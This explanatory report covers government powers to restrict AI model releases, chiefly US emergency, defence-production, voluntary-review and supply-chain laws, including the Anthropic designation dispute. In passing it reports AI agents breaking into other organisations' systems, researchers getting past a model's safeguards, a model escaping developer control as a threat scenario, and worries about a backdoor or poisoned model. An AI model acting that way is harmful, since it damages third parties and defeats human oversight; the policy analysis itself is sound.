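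The draft reflects two aims from a July speech in which, Webster notes, President Xi Jinping called for encouraging open source and for AI to remain secure and controllable. In The Straits Times' *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (2026), the columnist Catherine Thorbecke argues that Beijing is not cutting off open models now but is showing that it can. Even with an automatic licence, officials would learn of a release before the weights became public and could try to delay it if they considered the model dangerous.

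## United States: emergency and defence production powers

Export controls apply only when there is a transfer to a foreigner. Three other US statutes give the president wartime or emergency powers over private companies: the Defense Production Act of 1950, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA), and section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934. None of them mentions AI, and no president is known to have used one to stop a model.

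### Why a production law is a poor ban

Congress passed the Defense Production Act so the government could get the goods it needed for the Korean War. The original Act also allowed the government to requisition property and control prices and wages, but Congress let those powers expire in 1953, according to the budget watchdog Taxpayers for Common Sense.

The surviving "priorities" power lets the government attach a rating to a contract, which the company must then fill before its unrated orders. During the COVID-19 pandemic, agencies used this power to get masks and ventilators sooner. A related "allocations" power lets the president direct how companies distribute materials, services and facilities. Bullock and colleagues point out that no president has used it since the end of the Cold War.

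A rated order requires a company to do certain work first, but it does not permanently ban other work. Bullock and colleagues describe two ways the government could use the Act as a partial licensing system. It could allocate scarce AI chips only to developers that met its safety requirements, or order the other developers to prioritise different work over dangerous models. They call this an unprecedentedly aggressive use of the law and think it unlikely.

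Either method could slow a training run by taking away computing power, but would have little effect on a finished model, especially if the developer planned to publish the weights, because uploading a file takes almost no computing power.

The Act also requires certain findings before the president can control a material's general distribution to civilians. Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) describes two of them: that the material is "scarce and critical", and that the government cannot otherwise meet defence needs without seriously disrupting the civilian market. Advanced chips might meet this test, but a trained model probably would not, since its developer can copy it at almost no cost.

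### Reports on large training runs

The Act's strongest use for AI so far has been to collect information. Section 705 lets the president obtain it "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise". President Biden's 2023 executive order apparently relied on this section to require reports from companies. The requirement covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Companies had to report on their training runs, security and test results, and on who held the model weights.

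Commerce said it had begun requiring these reports by late January 2024. The department had normally used section 705 for one-off industry surveys, and its last survey of AI was in 1994. The new duty applied "on an ongoing basis", which Bullock and colleagues consider unusual in peacetime.

Critics, including Republican officials, objected that the Act was about production, not restriction. Bullock and colleagues reply that safety testing is as much a part of making a sophisticated product as machining its parts, and that section 705 doesn't require a national emergency. This is a good defence of a reporting duty, which leaves the company free to release its model, but a much weaker defence of a ban.

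Commerce proposed a regulation in September 2024 that would have required quarterly reports, but had not finished it when President Trump revoked the executive order in January 2025. The revocation therefore ended the reporting programme. Section 705 did not change, so a president could demand similar reports with a new order.

Section 708 of the Act could also support a pause, but only among developers that chose to join. It gives companies a defence against antitrust claims when they carry out a voluntary agreement that the president has approved. Bullock and colleagues suggest that AI companies could use it to agree on shared safety standards or to limit how fast their training runs grow.

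### The Pentagon's threat to Anthropic

In February 2026 the Pentagon threatened to use the Act to get more access to a model, not to restrict it. Anthropic's military contract barred the use of its Claude models for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, and the Pentagon wanted to use them for any lawful purpose. At a meeting on 24 February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, until 27 February to agree. Bloomberg Government's *US Warns Anthropic to Allow Unrestricted Use of AI by Military* (2026) reports, citing people familiar with the meeting, that officials threatened either to invoke the Act and use the software anyway, or to declare Anthropic a supply-chain risk.

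Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*, concludes that the legality of an order under the Act depends on what the government demands. An order to supply the existing Claude on new contract terms looks more like ordinary procurement than an order to train a version without safeguards. Commerce's regulations let a company refuse a rated order for something it does not supply. Bullock and colleagues note that this limit is in the regulations, not the Act, so a president might be able to override it. Other lawyers doubt that the Act can force a company to make a new kind of product.

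Senator Elizabeth Warren objected that Congress had passed the Act to mobilise industry, "not to give Donald Trump and Pete Hegseth tools to extort American companies" (Bloomberg Government, *Anthropic Threat From Hegseth Faces Democratic Criticism*, 2026). By the Friday deadline, the administration had apparently dropped the threat and chosen the supply-chain designation instead, according to the legal publication Lawfare. As a result, no court has considered whether the Act can compel an AI company to change its terms of use.

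### An expiry date on 11 December

Most of the Act is temporary, and Congress has recently extended it for only a few months at a time. It lapsed in October and November 2025. Congress revived it until 30 January 2026, then extended it to 30 September, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026). A stopgap funding law signed on 2 September, described in GovConWire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*, moved the expiry date to 11 December 2026.

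The Defense Production Act was still in force in early December but was due to expire within days. Congress had not passed another stopgap by 30 November (Trapnell, 2026, *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms*). If the Act lapses again, agencies will not be able to issue new rated contracts, as the law firm Haynes Boone advised during the last lapse. The section on voluntary agreements has no expiry date (Congressional Research Service, 2025, *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act*).

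A House bill would extend the Act to 2031 but restrict the priorities power to declared national emergencies, natural disasters and public health emergencies. A committee approved it 41 to 0 in April 2026. Grabow (2026), in *The Defense Production Act*, a critique from the libertarian Cato Institute, argues that presidents of both parties have turned the law into a general tool of economic intervention. The bill would partly address that complaint, but a president could still use the priorities power by declaring an emergency.

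### Foreign interests under IEEPA

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) is the legal basis for most American economic sanctions, and unlike the Defense Production Act it expressly allows the president to "prevent or prohibit" transactions. The president must first declare a national emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes wholly or largely from abroad. Orders under the act can then cover dealings in property in which a foreign country or foreign national has "any interest". Wilful violations are punishable by up to 20 years in prison.

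The Treasury Department reads "any interest" to include indirect interests, and courts have usually accepted that reading. A foreign customer's contract with an AI company could therefore qualify, and a foreign investor's stake in the company might too. But when an American developer sells access to an American customer, the transaction ordinarily involves no foreign interest.

The requirement of a foreign threat is a further obstacle. It would fit evidence that Russian or Chinese hackers were using an American model, but would be harder to meet if the danger were an American criminal using the model or the model escaping its developer's control.

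IEEPA is better suited to monitoring or cutting off foreign users. Biden's 2023 order also relied on it, directing Commerce to require American cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained large models. Commerce proposed a rule in January 2024 but did not finalize it before Biden left office. An order to cut off foreign customers could still stop a service in the United States, as the June 2026 export control order did.

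### The exemption that protected TikTok

Even where there is a foreign interest, IEEPA does not let the president regulate the import or export of "information or informational materials", directly or indirectly. Congress added this exemption in 1988, after officials used sanctions to seize foreign books and magazines. In 1994 Congress extended it to materials "regardless of format or medium of transmission". The Act's examples include films, photographs, artworks and news feeds. A separate exemption covers personal communications that transfer nothing of value.

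These exemptions defeated President Trump's first attempt to ban TikTok, the video app owned by the Chinese company ByteDance. In August 2020 he used IEEPA to prohibit transactions with ByteDance. Commerce then ordered app stores to stop offering TikTok from 27 September, and internet companies to stop hosting it from 12 November.

Carl Nichols, a federal judge in Washington, suspended the download ban hours before it was due to start. In October a judge in Pennsylvania suspended the November restrictions in *Marland v. Trump*, a case brought by three people who made videos for the app. Nichols also blocked those restrictions in December. The government argued that it was regulating business services, not the videos. The judges found that cutting off the services would at least indirectly stop Americans from exchanging videos with people abroad, which the exemption forbids.

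These rulings were preliminary, and President Biden revoked the order in 2021 before an appeals court could decide the question. Congress later passed a separate statute to force TikTok's sale.

A developer could make a similar argument about a chatbot, which sends text and images across borders. The government could reply that the Treasury has long interpreted the exemption to cover only material that already exists, while a chatbot writes its answer after the customer asks. It could also cite the Treasury's Iran sanctions regulations, which deny the exemption to exports of software subject to export control rules. But in 2024 the Supreme Court told judges to interpret statutes themselves rather than defer to an agency's reading.

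Published weights are a harder case. They already exist as a file, so the words "regardless of format" might cover them. But people use weights mainly to run a program, and a court might consider them a tool rather than information, as it might under the First Amendment.

### What the tariff ruling changed

In February 2026 the Supreme Court rejected another broad reading of IEEPA. Trump had used the Act to impose tariffs on imports from nearly every country, relying on the power it gives the president to "regulate" importation. In *Learning Resources v. Trump*, the Court held by six votes to three that this power does not include imposing tariffs. IEEPA doesn't mention tariffs, and no earlier president had used it to impose them.

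The ruling weakens only some of the possible orders against AI models. The Act mentions prohibitions and licences, so an order forbidding a developer to serve certain foreign customers is much closer to its text than a tariff. But the text also limits the power through the foreign-interest requirement and the informational materials exemption. After *Learning Resources*, a president would have trouble persuading the Court that a general word such as "regulate" allows a licensing system for models used entirely inside the United States.

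### Closing communications facilities

Section 706, which is section 606 of Title 47 in the US Code, contains an express power to close facilities and does not require a foreign interest. Its conditions depend on the type of facility:

| Facility | What the president must proclaim | What the president can order |
|---|---|---|
| Radio stations, and certain navigation devices | War, a threat of war, public peril, disaster or another national emergency | Closure, removal of equipment, or government use or control |
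| Facilities for wire communication | A state or threat of war involving the United States | The same |

The president must also judge that the order is necessary for national security or defence. If the government takes over a facility, it must pay the owner just compensation.

Bullock and colleagues suggest that the powers available in a national emergency, the easier trigger to meet, might cover computers and servers, because the law refers to devices that emit electromagnetic radiation. Electronic equipment does emit weak radio waves, but the power to close such devices covers only those "suitable for use as a navigational aid beyond five miles". Congress was worried about enemy aircraft following radio signals, and a server is of no use for that.

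The government has a stronger case under the wire provision, which Congress added in January 1942. The Communications Act defines wire communication to include facilities and services "incidental to" sending signals by cable. The government could argue that a data centre hosting a chatbot qualifies, since it receives and answers messages over cables. The owner could reply that the data centre's main work is computation, and that Congress had telephone and telegraph networks in mind. No court has decided this question.

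Closing a data centre would also be a crude way to stop a model, because the same building may host hospital records and banking systems. The developer could move the weights to another site unless the president closed that one too. Government control of the facility might work better, because officials could shut down one model and leave everything else running. Bullock and colleagues rate the section as unlikely to be used for AI.

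### The case for emergency use, and the demand for clear authority

Mark and Scher accept that emergency powers may allow the government to restrict dangerous AI "in a true emergency", though they favour an approval system that would act much earlier. Emergency laws are broad because legislators cannot predict every crisis, and judges rarely question a president's finding that an emergency exists. A president could also combine the statutes, using the International Emergency Economic Powers Act to cut off foreign users and the Defense Production Act to demand test results. Most companies would probably comply with such orders before challenging them in court.

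The main objection comes from the major questions doctrine, which requires clear authorisation from Congress. Mark and Scher say that release approvals would therefore need a new law. The Supreme Court applied the doctrine in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022) to reject a plan for shifting electricity generation away from coal. Three of the six justices in the *Learning Resources* majority also relied on it, while the other three thought the ordinary reading of IEEPA was enough to decide the case.

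This requirement can still apply in an emergency. In 2021, during the pandemic, the Court ended a national ban on evictions because the public health law behind it did not clearly authorise one. In 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman ordered the seizure of most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. A district judge blocked the seizure three weeks later, and the Supreme Court upheld the judge's decision within two months of Truman's order, in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. In 1947, Congress had considered giving the president such a power and chosen not to.

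The doctrine threatens a permanent licensing system more than a short order against one model. A two-week halt backed by test results would affect fewer companies and look more like the temporary measures that emergency laws exist to permit. But a declared emergency can last for decades, and presidents have renewed the one declared over Iran in 1979 every year since.

Suppose an American developer plans to publish the weights of a model that can help people make a biological weapon, and there is no threat of war. The Defense Production Act contains no clear power to forbid publication. IEEPA would require a foreign threat and a foreign interest, and the developer could invoke the informational materials exemption. Section 706 would not apply to the wire network without a threat of war. A judge might still hesitate to suspend a presidential order blocking publication, because the court could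 allow publication later but could not reverse it.

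## United States: voluntary review and informal pressure before release

In 2026, developers limited access to some of the most capable American AI models at the US government's request. No law gives officials a general power to forbid a model's release. Developers voluntarily give the government early access under testing agreements and an executive order. Critics call this arrangement a licensing system that Congress never approved.

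### Testing agreements with CAISI

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, tests models from companies that agree to share them. OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first agreements in August 2024, when CAISI was called the US AI Safety Institute. The companies promised the institute access to major new models before and after release so that it could study the models' abilities and risks. Later that year, it tested OpenAI's o1 and a version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before the companies released them.

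CAISI cannot block a release. But it is part of the Commerce Department, which also runs export controls, so a company that shares a model for testing may be giving the department evidence for an order against it.

In May 2026, *Kicking the Tires* (Ball and Frazier, 2026) proposed building on these agreements. Developers would give CAISI two or three weeks with a model before releasing it. If CAISI found that the model threatened critical infrastructure, it would warn CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency. CISA could then use an existing emergency fund to help public bodies and businesses start finding and fixing weaknesses in their systems before the release. The release would still go ahead.

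CISA's director can use these emergency powers only if a "specific significant incident" is likely to occur imminently. Ball and Frazier think the mass release of a model with strong hacking abilities would probably qualify. They cite a British government test in which Anthropic's Mythos carried out a 32-step attack on a corporate network with some reliability, work that would take people 20 hours. A sceptic could reply that a general ability to hack is not a specific incident.

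### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, after the White House postponed the signing amid industry concerns about overregulation. The order gives the government up to 30 days to assess the most capable models. An earlier outline would have allowed 90 days, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026).

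The text, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA 60 days to set up two things. One was a classified set of tests for hacking ability, with a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides which models qualify. The other was a voluntary framework that lets developers:

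- ask the government whether a model under development is covered
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days
- work with the government to choose "trusted partners" that get early access.

The 30 days come before release to the trusted partners, and the order does not limit how long the model can stay with them before public release. Suppose a developer gives the government access on 1 September and its partners access on 1 October. If officials then ask the developer to keep the model with those partners until December, the public waits three months without anyone exceeding the 30 days.

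The threshold measures only hacking ability, so it would not cover a model that could help someone make a pathogen but was poor at hacking. The law firm Linklaters notes in *New U.S. AI Executive Order Favors Tech Innovation While Prioritizing Security* that developers may not know where the threshold lies until the NSA has made its decision. According to Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order on AI and Cybersecurity*, the order gives no criteria for choosing trusted partners.

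The order also states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". This clause limits only what officials can do under that section, so Linklaters overstates it by calling it a ban on mandatory preclearance. Another section preserves agencies' existing legal powers, and ten days after the order the Commerce Department used its export control powers to restrict two Anthropic models. Developers cannot sue to enforce the clause, because the order creates no rights that a court can enforce.

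### Requests to Anthropic and OpenAI

Officials began making requests before there was an order. In April, Anthropic announced Mythos but shared it only with selected organisations because of its hacking abilities. It then planned to add about 70 more, for a total of roughly 120. The White House told the company that it opposed the plan on security and computing grounds, according to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*.

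Anthropic replied that "compute is not a constraint" and that it was still discussing new partners with the government, according to Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026). The safety argument could support either side, because each new partner was another place the model could leak from, but also another organisation that could use it to find flaws in its own systems before attackers did.

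In June the administration made a similar request to OpenAI. The company had planned to release GPT-5.6 to everyone on 26 June. Instead it offered the model to a small group of partners while officials carried out a cybersecurity review, according to ABC News' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (2026). OpenAI said it had told the government who the partners were. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, went further and told staff that the government would be "approving access customer by customer" (McNeal, 2026, *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns*).

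On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad launch. Other reports that month described the White House as choosing who got access to new models. The White House says it does not approve releases. That may be formally accurate, because OpenAI remained legally free to ignore the request, but it is hard to reconcile with Altman's account.

| | Executive Order 14409 | GPT-5.6 |
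|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Those above a classified hacking threshold | A model launched five weeks before the threshold was due |
| Choice of early users | Developer and government together | Government approval of each customer, according to Altman |
| Approval for public release | None | "Green light" from the administration after 12 days |

Anthropic's Mythos 5 also became available again to a list of trusted partners on 26 June. Two competing developers were therefore serving only small groups of customers known to the government, one because of a legal order and the other because of a request.

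### The unpublished framework

The White House said it had finished the voluntary framework by the 1 August deadline, but would not disclose its contents or who had seen it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). The framework may not have been quite finished, because when more than ten companies met officials at the White House on 4 August to review it, participants were still discussing whether they needed another meeting to settle details (高, 2026, *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？*).

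Two people with knowledge of that meeting said that the voluntary tests would not cover open-weight models for now. Review before release matters most for these models. Three senior officials jointly led the work on the framework, and the government did not name one person to take charge of it.

Five Democratic senators asked the White House to explain its criteria for evaluating models. In September a coalition of groups from the left and right called for them to be published. Stan (2026) argues in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that secrecy favours the big companies, which have read the rules. A smaller developer cannot prepare for tests it has never seen or tell whether officials are treating it like its competitors.

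On 13 October, with the framework still unpublished, Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, asked which models it covered and whether it prevented developers from sharing models with foreign governments (Conner 2026, *The Many Open Questions*). The second question matters to Britain and the EU, whose own testers also want access before release. By early December the White House had apparently still not published the framework.

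### Pledges on audits and internal controls

In late September, after AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic had broken into other organisations' systems, the White House secured a further agreement, the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The companies promised internal controls to monitor their models, outside audits, and an independent board committee to review progress. President Trump called the agreement "morally binding", but nobody announced a way to enforce it, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

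A White House task force, the Super Intelligence Force, adopted its charter on 15 October and has 120 days, until mid-February 2027, to advise on how the government should handle AI. It commissioned a report on cybersecurity, biological risks and control of models (Gold, 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*). The task force also told companies to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

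On 3 December the White House published deadlines for the September promises. By 31 December each company is to form an internal safety monitoring team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 minimum internal standards for those controls are due, and the companies aim to hold a board committee meeting. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) points out that the pledges are still voluntary and that the audits have no completion deadline. A company could therefore hire its auditor on time and release several models before the auditor reported.

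### Why companies comply

Government contracts give companies one reason to comply. TechTarget doubts that the review is voluntary in practice for companies that sell to federal agencies or are bidding for contracts. Anthropic had reason not to defy an objection to the Mythos plan in the spring. It was trying to repair its relations with the administration after its dispute with the Pentagon, and the White House was considering an order to bring the company back into federal use.

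The June export order also showed what could happen to a company that refused. Anthropic's public model was offline for 18 days. OpenAI, which cooperated, waited 12 days for permission to launch widely and could serve some customers in the meantime. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* describes the order as an implicit threat to all future frontier models. 高 quotes Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, who calls the arrangement a "soft compliance system" in which companies cannot realistically refuse once the White House sees a national security risk.

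Anthropic has even less freedom to refuse a voluntary review, because the Commerce Department could reimpose the controls if the company broke its promise of early access to some future models. Taking part may therefore be a condition of staying on the market.

A company's agreement to delay a release does not prove that the government coerced it, because companies also have their own reasons to cooperate. Ball and Frazier argue that no developer wants the public to blame a cyberattack on a model it released without government testing. Developers may also hope that cooperation will prevent stricter laws. This does not explain Anthropic's position, since the company has called for mandatory testing and for a government power to block high-risk models.

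### The dispute over de facto licensing

Ball and Frazier conclude that the president probably cannot use the emergency or defence production laws to force developers into a review. They see no need for compulsion, because voluntary tests can give defenders the warning they need.

That argument predates the June export order and the limits on GPT-5.6. It depends on a fixed testing period and published, objective tests. The administration adopted the voluntary part of the idea but kept the tests secret, and GPT-5.6's limited launch had no announced end date.

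The Center for American Progress argues that the steps together amount to a licensing system, though no single step created one. The government sets the standard, helps decide who gets early access to a model, and influences when the public gets it. The think tank accepts that a president may sometimes need to restrict a dangerous model, and that the action against Anthropic might have been legitimate. It objects to the process being unpublished and having no authority from Congress. It wants lawmakers to create a temporary power to restrict models, with mandatory disclosure and access to the courts.

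The libertarian Cato Institute warns of political favouritism. The Center for American Progress gives a hypothetical example: before an election, officials secretly name the Republican National Committee a trusted partner but leave out the Democratic National Committee. There is no evidence that this has happened, but with no published criteria, an excluded organisation would struggle to show that officials had treated it unfairly.

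"De facto licensing" describes the GPT-5.6 launch fairly well, since a developer with a finished product waited for the government to agree to its release. It is less clear that the United States has a de facto licensing system. Under a licensing law, releasing a model without approval would be illegal, and every developer above the threshold would have to apply. The clearest evidence of a US system is one 12-day delay, and open-weight developers are outside the process.

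### What could happen to a company that refused

Executive Order 14409 contains no penalty for refusing to share a model or releasing it early, so the government would have to use another power to respond. It could demand information under the Defense Production Act, stop buying from the developer, or require an export licence for foreign users. None of these powers clearly allows officials to make a developer hand over an unreleased model for testing or to forbid it from serving American citizens.

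A company that gave in to such threats might later argue in court that its consent was coerced. The most useful precedents concern speech. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), a Rhode Island commission sent book distributors lists of titles it considered unsuitable for young people and reminded them that it could recommend prosecution. The Supreme Court held that this was unconstitutional censorship, even though the commission had no power to ban books and claimed only to give advice. In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), the Court unanimously confirmed that officials may not coerce private companies into suppressing speech on the government's behalf.

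These cases would help a developer most if officials had demanded changes to a model's political answers. They would help less if officials had delayed a release over the model's hacking ability, because the government could say it was concerned with what the software does and not with any opinion it expresses.

Ordinary administrative law offers less recourse, because courts generally review only final agency actions that have legal consequences, and a phone call asking a company to wait usually has none. Customers who lost access would also have to show that the government caused the delay. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), the Supreme Court rejected a case about federal pressure on social media companies because the plaintiffs had not shown a close enough link between the pressure and the restrictions on their posts. OpenAI's customers would have had better evidence, since Altman publicly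 attributed the limited launch to a government request, but the limits would probably have ended before a judge could rule.

A developer might have a clearer case if it refused and the government then issued a formal order, because a court could examine the order's legal basis. The developer would have to obey the order in the meantime.

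## National security exclusion of suppliers and foreign models

Governments can exclude an untrusted supplier without assessing what its AI models can do. Most exclusions cover only what the government buys or uses, so everyone else can keep using the models. The United States also has two powers that can remove a foreign supplier's product from the whole market: the Commerce Department's technology supply-chain rules and the statute Congress passed against TikTok.

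### Two laws on supply-chain risk

In March 2026 the Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, used two statutes to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk. The first, section 3252 of Title 10 of the US Code, dates from 2010, when Congress worried that the global technology trade had left military systems open to attack. The second, section 4713 of Title 41, is part of a 2018 law on supply-chain security in government purchasing.

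| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who can use it? | The Pentagon | The heads of federal agencies |
| Who poses the risk? | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What is the risk? | Sabotage, malicious functions or other subversion of a system | Sabotage, malicious functions, data extraction or other manipulation of a product |
| What can the agency exclude? | Technology for national security systems | Contracts and subcontracts involving information technology |
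| Does the supplier get a hearing first? | No, but the Pentagon must explain itself to Congress | Yes, unless the matter is urgent |
| Which court reviews it? | A federal district court | The federal appeals court in Washington, known as the D.C. Circuit |

Both laws require a written finding that the exclusion is necessary to protect national security and that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available. The Pentagon more often applies the "supply-chain risk" label to companies suspected of ties to hostile governments, according to *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'* (Croxton, 2026).

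### The contract dispute with Anthropic

US defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to accept a contract term allowing "all lawful uses". The company agreed to drop most of its restrictions, but not those on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. It said Claude was not yet reliable enough for such weapons. The Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) recounts that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

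Anthropic refused the Pentagon's final demand on 26 February 2026. The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with up to six months to phase it out. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then announced the designation on social media and barred military contractors from "any commercial activity" with the company.

Hegseth's ban on commercial activity with Anthropic went far beyond government purchasing. Amazon, for example, supplies cloud services to the Pentagon and computing power to Anthropic, so the ban, read literally, would have required it to stop supplying one of them. The government later conceded that no statute authorised this part of the order. Anthropic estimated that the measures together could cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars.

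On 9 March Anthropic sued in California over the section 3252 designation and in the D.C. Circuit over the section 4713 designation. The California court suspended the section 3252 designation on 26 March. On 8 April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the section 4713 designation, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The D.C. Circuit weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against interference with the military's supply of AI during a war.

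### The California ruling

Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims on 27 August. The government's justification rested on a four-page memo by Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who was negotiating the contract. Michael warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. But the evidence showed that Anthropic could not access, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon had installed it.

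The government then argued instead that Anthropic might "poison" a future version before delivering it. Lin replied that the Pentagon and its contractors test every new model first. Testing is only a partial safeguard, because testers can miss a backdoor if they do not know what input triggers it. However, this applies to any developer's model, and the government conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than its competitors'.

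Lin held that section 3252 covers covert sabotage, not an open disagreement about contract terms. She found that the Pentagon had not properly considered less intrusive measures and that the risk assessment had come from the wrong official. The day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael emailed Anthropic that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. Lin considered this inconsistent with a real fear of sabotage.

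Lin's broadest finding was that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for its public criticism. Michael had written in his memo that the risk had grown as the company behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Lin struck down the section 3252 designation and found that Anthropic was entitled to a permanent injunction, but the Pentagon remained free to buy from other suppliers.

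The government was expected to appeal, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). It had already appealed against the March suspension.

### The appeals ruling and the dissent

On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the section 4713 designation by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, wrote that the Pentagon had "ample support" for finding a security risk. Restrictions that Anthropic trains into Claude had sometimes stopped it from doing tasks for government users. A dispute over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in an overseas operation had also left the Pentagon unsure that the model would perform when needed.

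The ruling depends on the meaning of "manipulate". Anthropic argued that the word implies ill intent because it follows "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce" in the statute. The majority gave it a neutral dictionary meaning, to skilfully arrange, operate or control. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) explains that this reading considers what Anthropic does to the model, regardless of its motive. CCIA, a technology trade association, had filed a brief supporting Anthropic.

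Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, concluding that Congress had written the law to stop "nefarious actors" who use deception. She warned that the majority's definition would cover any contractor willing to enforce restrictions that the Pentagon considers unreasonable. *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Frazier, 2026) also criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's statements about the law support the opposite reading.

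The two courts also disagreed about the facts. According to the California record, one set of refused requests came from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the commercial version of Claude, not the government version. Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem. An Anthropic executive had asked a contractor about Claude's use in the overseas operation, but Amodei told the Pentagon before the designation that the company had no objection. These details weaken the majority's examples, but not its broader point that a developer's training choices limit what the military can do with a model.

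The courts' readings of the two statutes are compatible, because section 3252 refers to an adversary and section 4713 to any person. Their First Amendment rulings are harder to reconcile. Katsas found no causal link between Anthropic's advocacy and the designation (quoted in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree*, 2026). Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety for years while the Pentagon gave it more work, and the Pentagon acted only after the company refused the contract term. This timeline is good evidence that the refusal triggered the designation, but it does not explain why Michael's memo listed the company's conduct in the press as part of the risk.

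The majority also rejected Anthropic's claim that it should have had a hearing first, because the Pentagon had notified it promptly and let it contest the decision afterwards. Henderson did not reach the constitutional claims.

### What the designation still covers

On 13 October Anthropic asked all the active judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued in its petition that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably take the case, since it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The request was still pending on 20 November and apparently remained so in early December.

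In the meantime, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its contracts and subcontracts. The designation does not stop a civilian agency from buying Claude, though the agency's head could make a separate finding under section 4713.

The designation also leaves Anthropic free to sell to commercial customers. In the California case, government lawyers said that military contractors could still use Claude in work for other customers, according to Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*. They added that the section 3252 designation would not stop a contractor from using Claude under a general licence to write software for a military system. Some companies may still avoid Anthropic's products. After the appeals ruling, lawyers at Blank Rome advised contractors to consider whether to drop them entirely, according to Law360's *What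 Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*.

Section 4713 can work against safety. The Pentagon excluded Anthropic because the company restricted what its model could do. Three months later, the Commerce Department cut off foreign access to Fable 5 after researchers got past the model's safeguards. Under the majority's reading, one agency could stop buying from a developer because of a restriction that another agency wants the developer to strengthen.

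### Government bans on DeepSeek

Governments have acted against foreign models mostly through their power as buyers and employers, especially against those of the Chinese company DeepSeek. Its chatbot became popular worldwide in January 2025. DeepSeek's privacy policy said it stored users' data in China, where the law requires companies to assist the intelligence services.

In January 2025 the US Navy warned its personnel against using DeepSeek. On 31 January Texas became the first state to ban the app from government devices, and New York and Virginia followed in February. In December 2025 Congress used the annual defence authorisation law to require the Pentagon to remove AI developed by DeepSeek or its affiliated hedge fund, High-Flyer.

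Australia ordered its government agencies to remove DeepSeek's products from their systems in February 2025. Taiwan barred government departments from using DeepSeek's services, and several South Korean ministries blocked access to them on their computers. The Czech government banned DeepSeek from public administration in July 2025. Privacy regulators in Italy and South Korea also used data protection law to restrict the app for the general public.

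A government can ban an app from its own devices within a day, without proving that the app has done any harm. DeepSeek has little basis for challenging such a ban in court, because no company has a right to have officials use its product. But the ban covers only government devices, so a Texas state employee could still use DeepSeek on a personal phone after work.

A ban's wording determines whether it covers DeepSeek's weights as well as its app. A rule against the app or website might still allow an agency to run the weights on its own servers, which sends no data to China. The defence authorisation law refers to AI that DeepSeek developed, so it is harder to avoid by changing where the model runs.

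### How Commerce banned Kaspersky

In September 2017 the Department of Homeland Security ordered civilian agencies to remove software made by Kaspersky, a Russian antivirus company, and Congress soon extended the ban to the whole federal government. American households and businesses could keep buying the software until July 2024, when a ban on sales to the public took effect.

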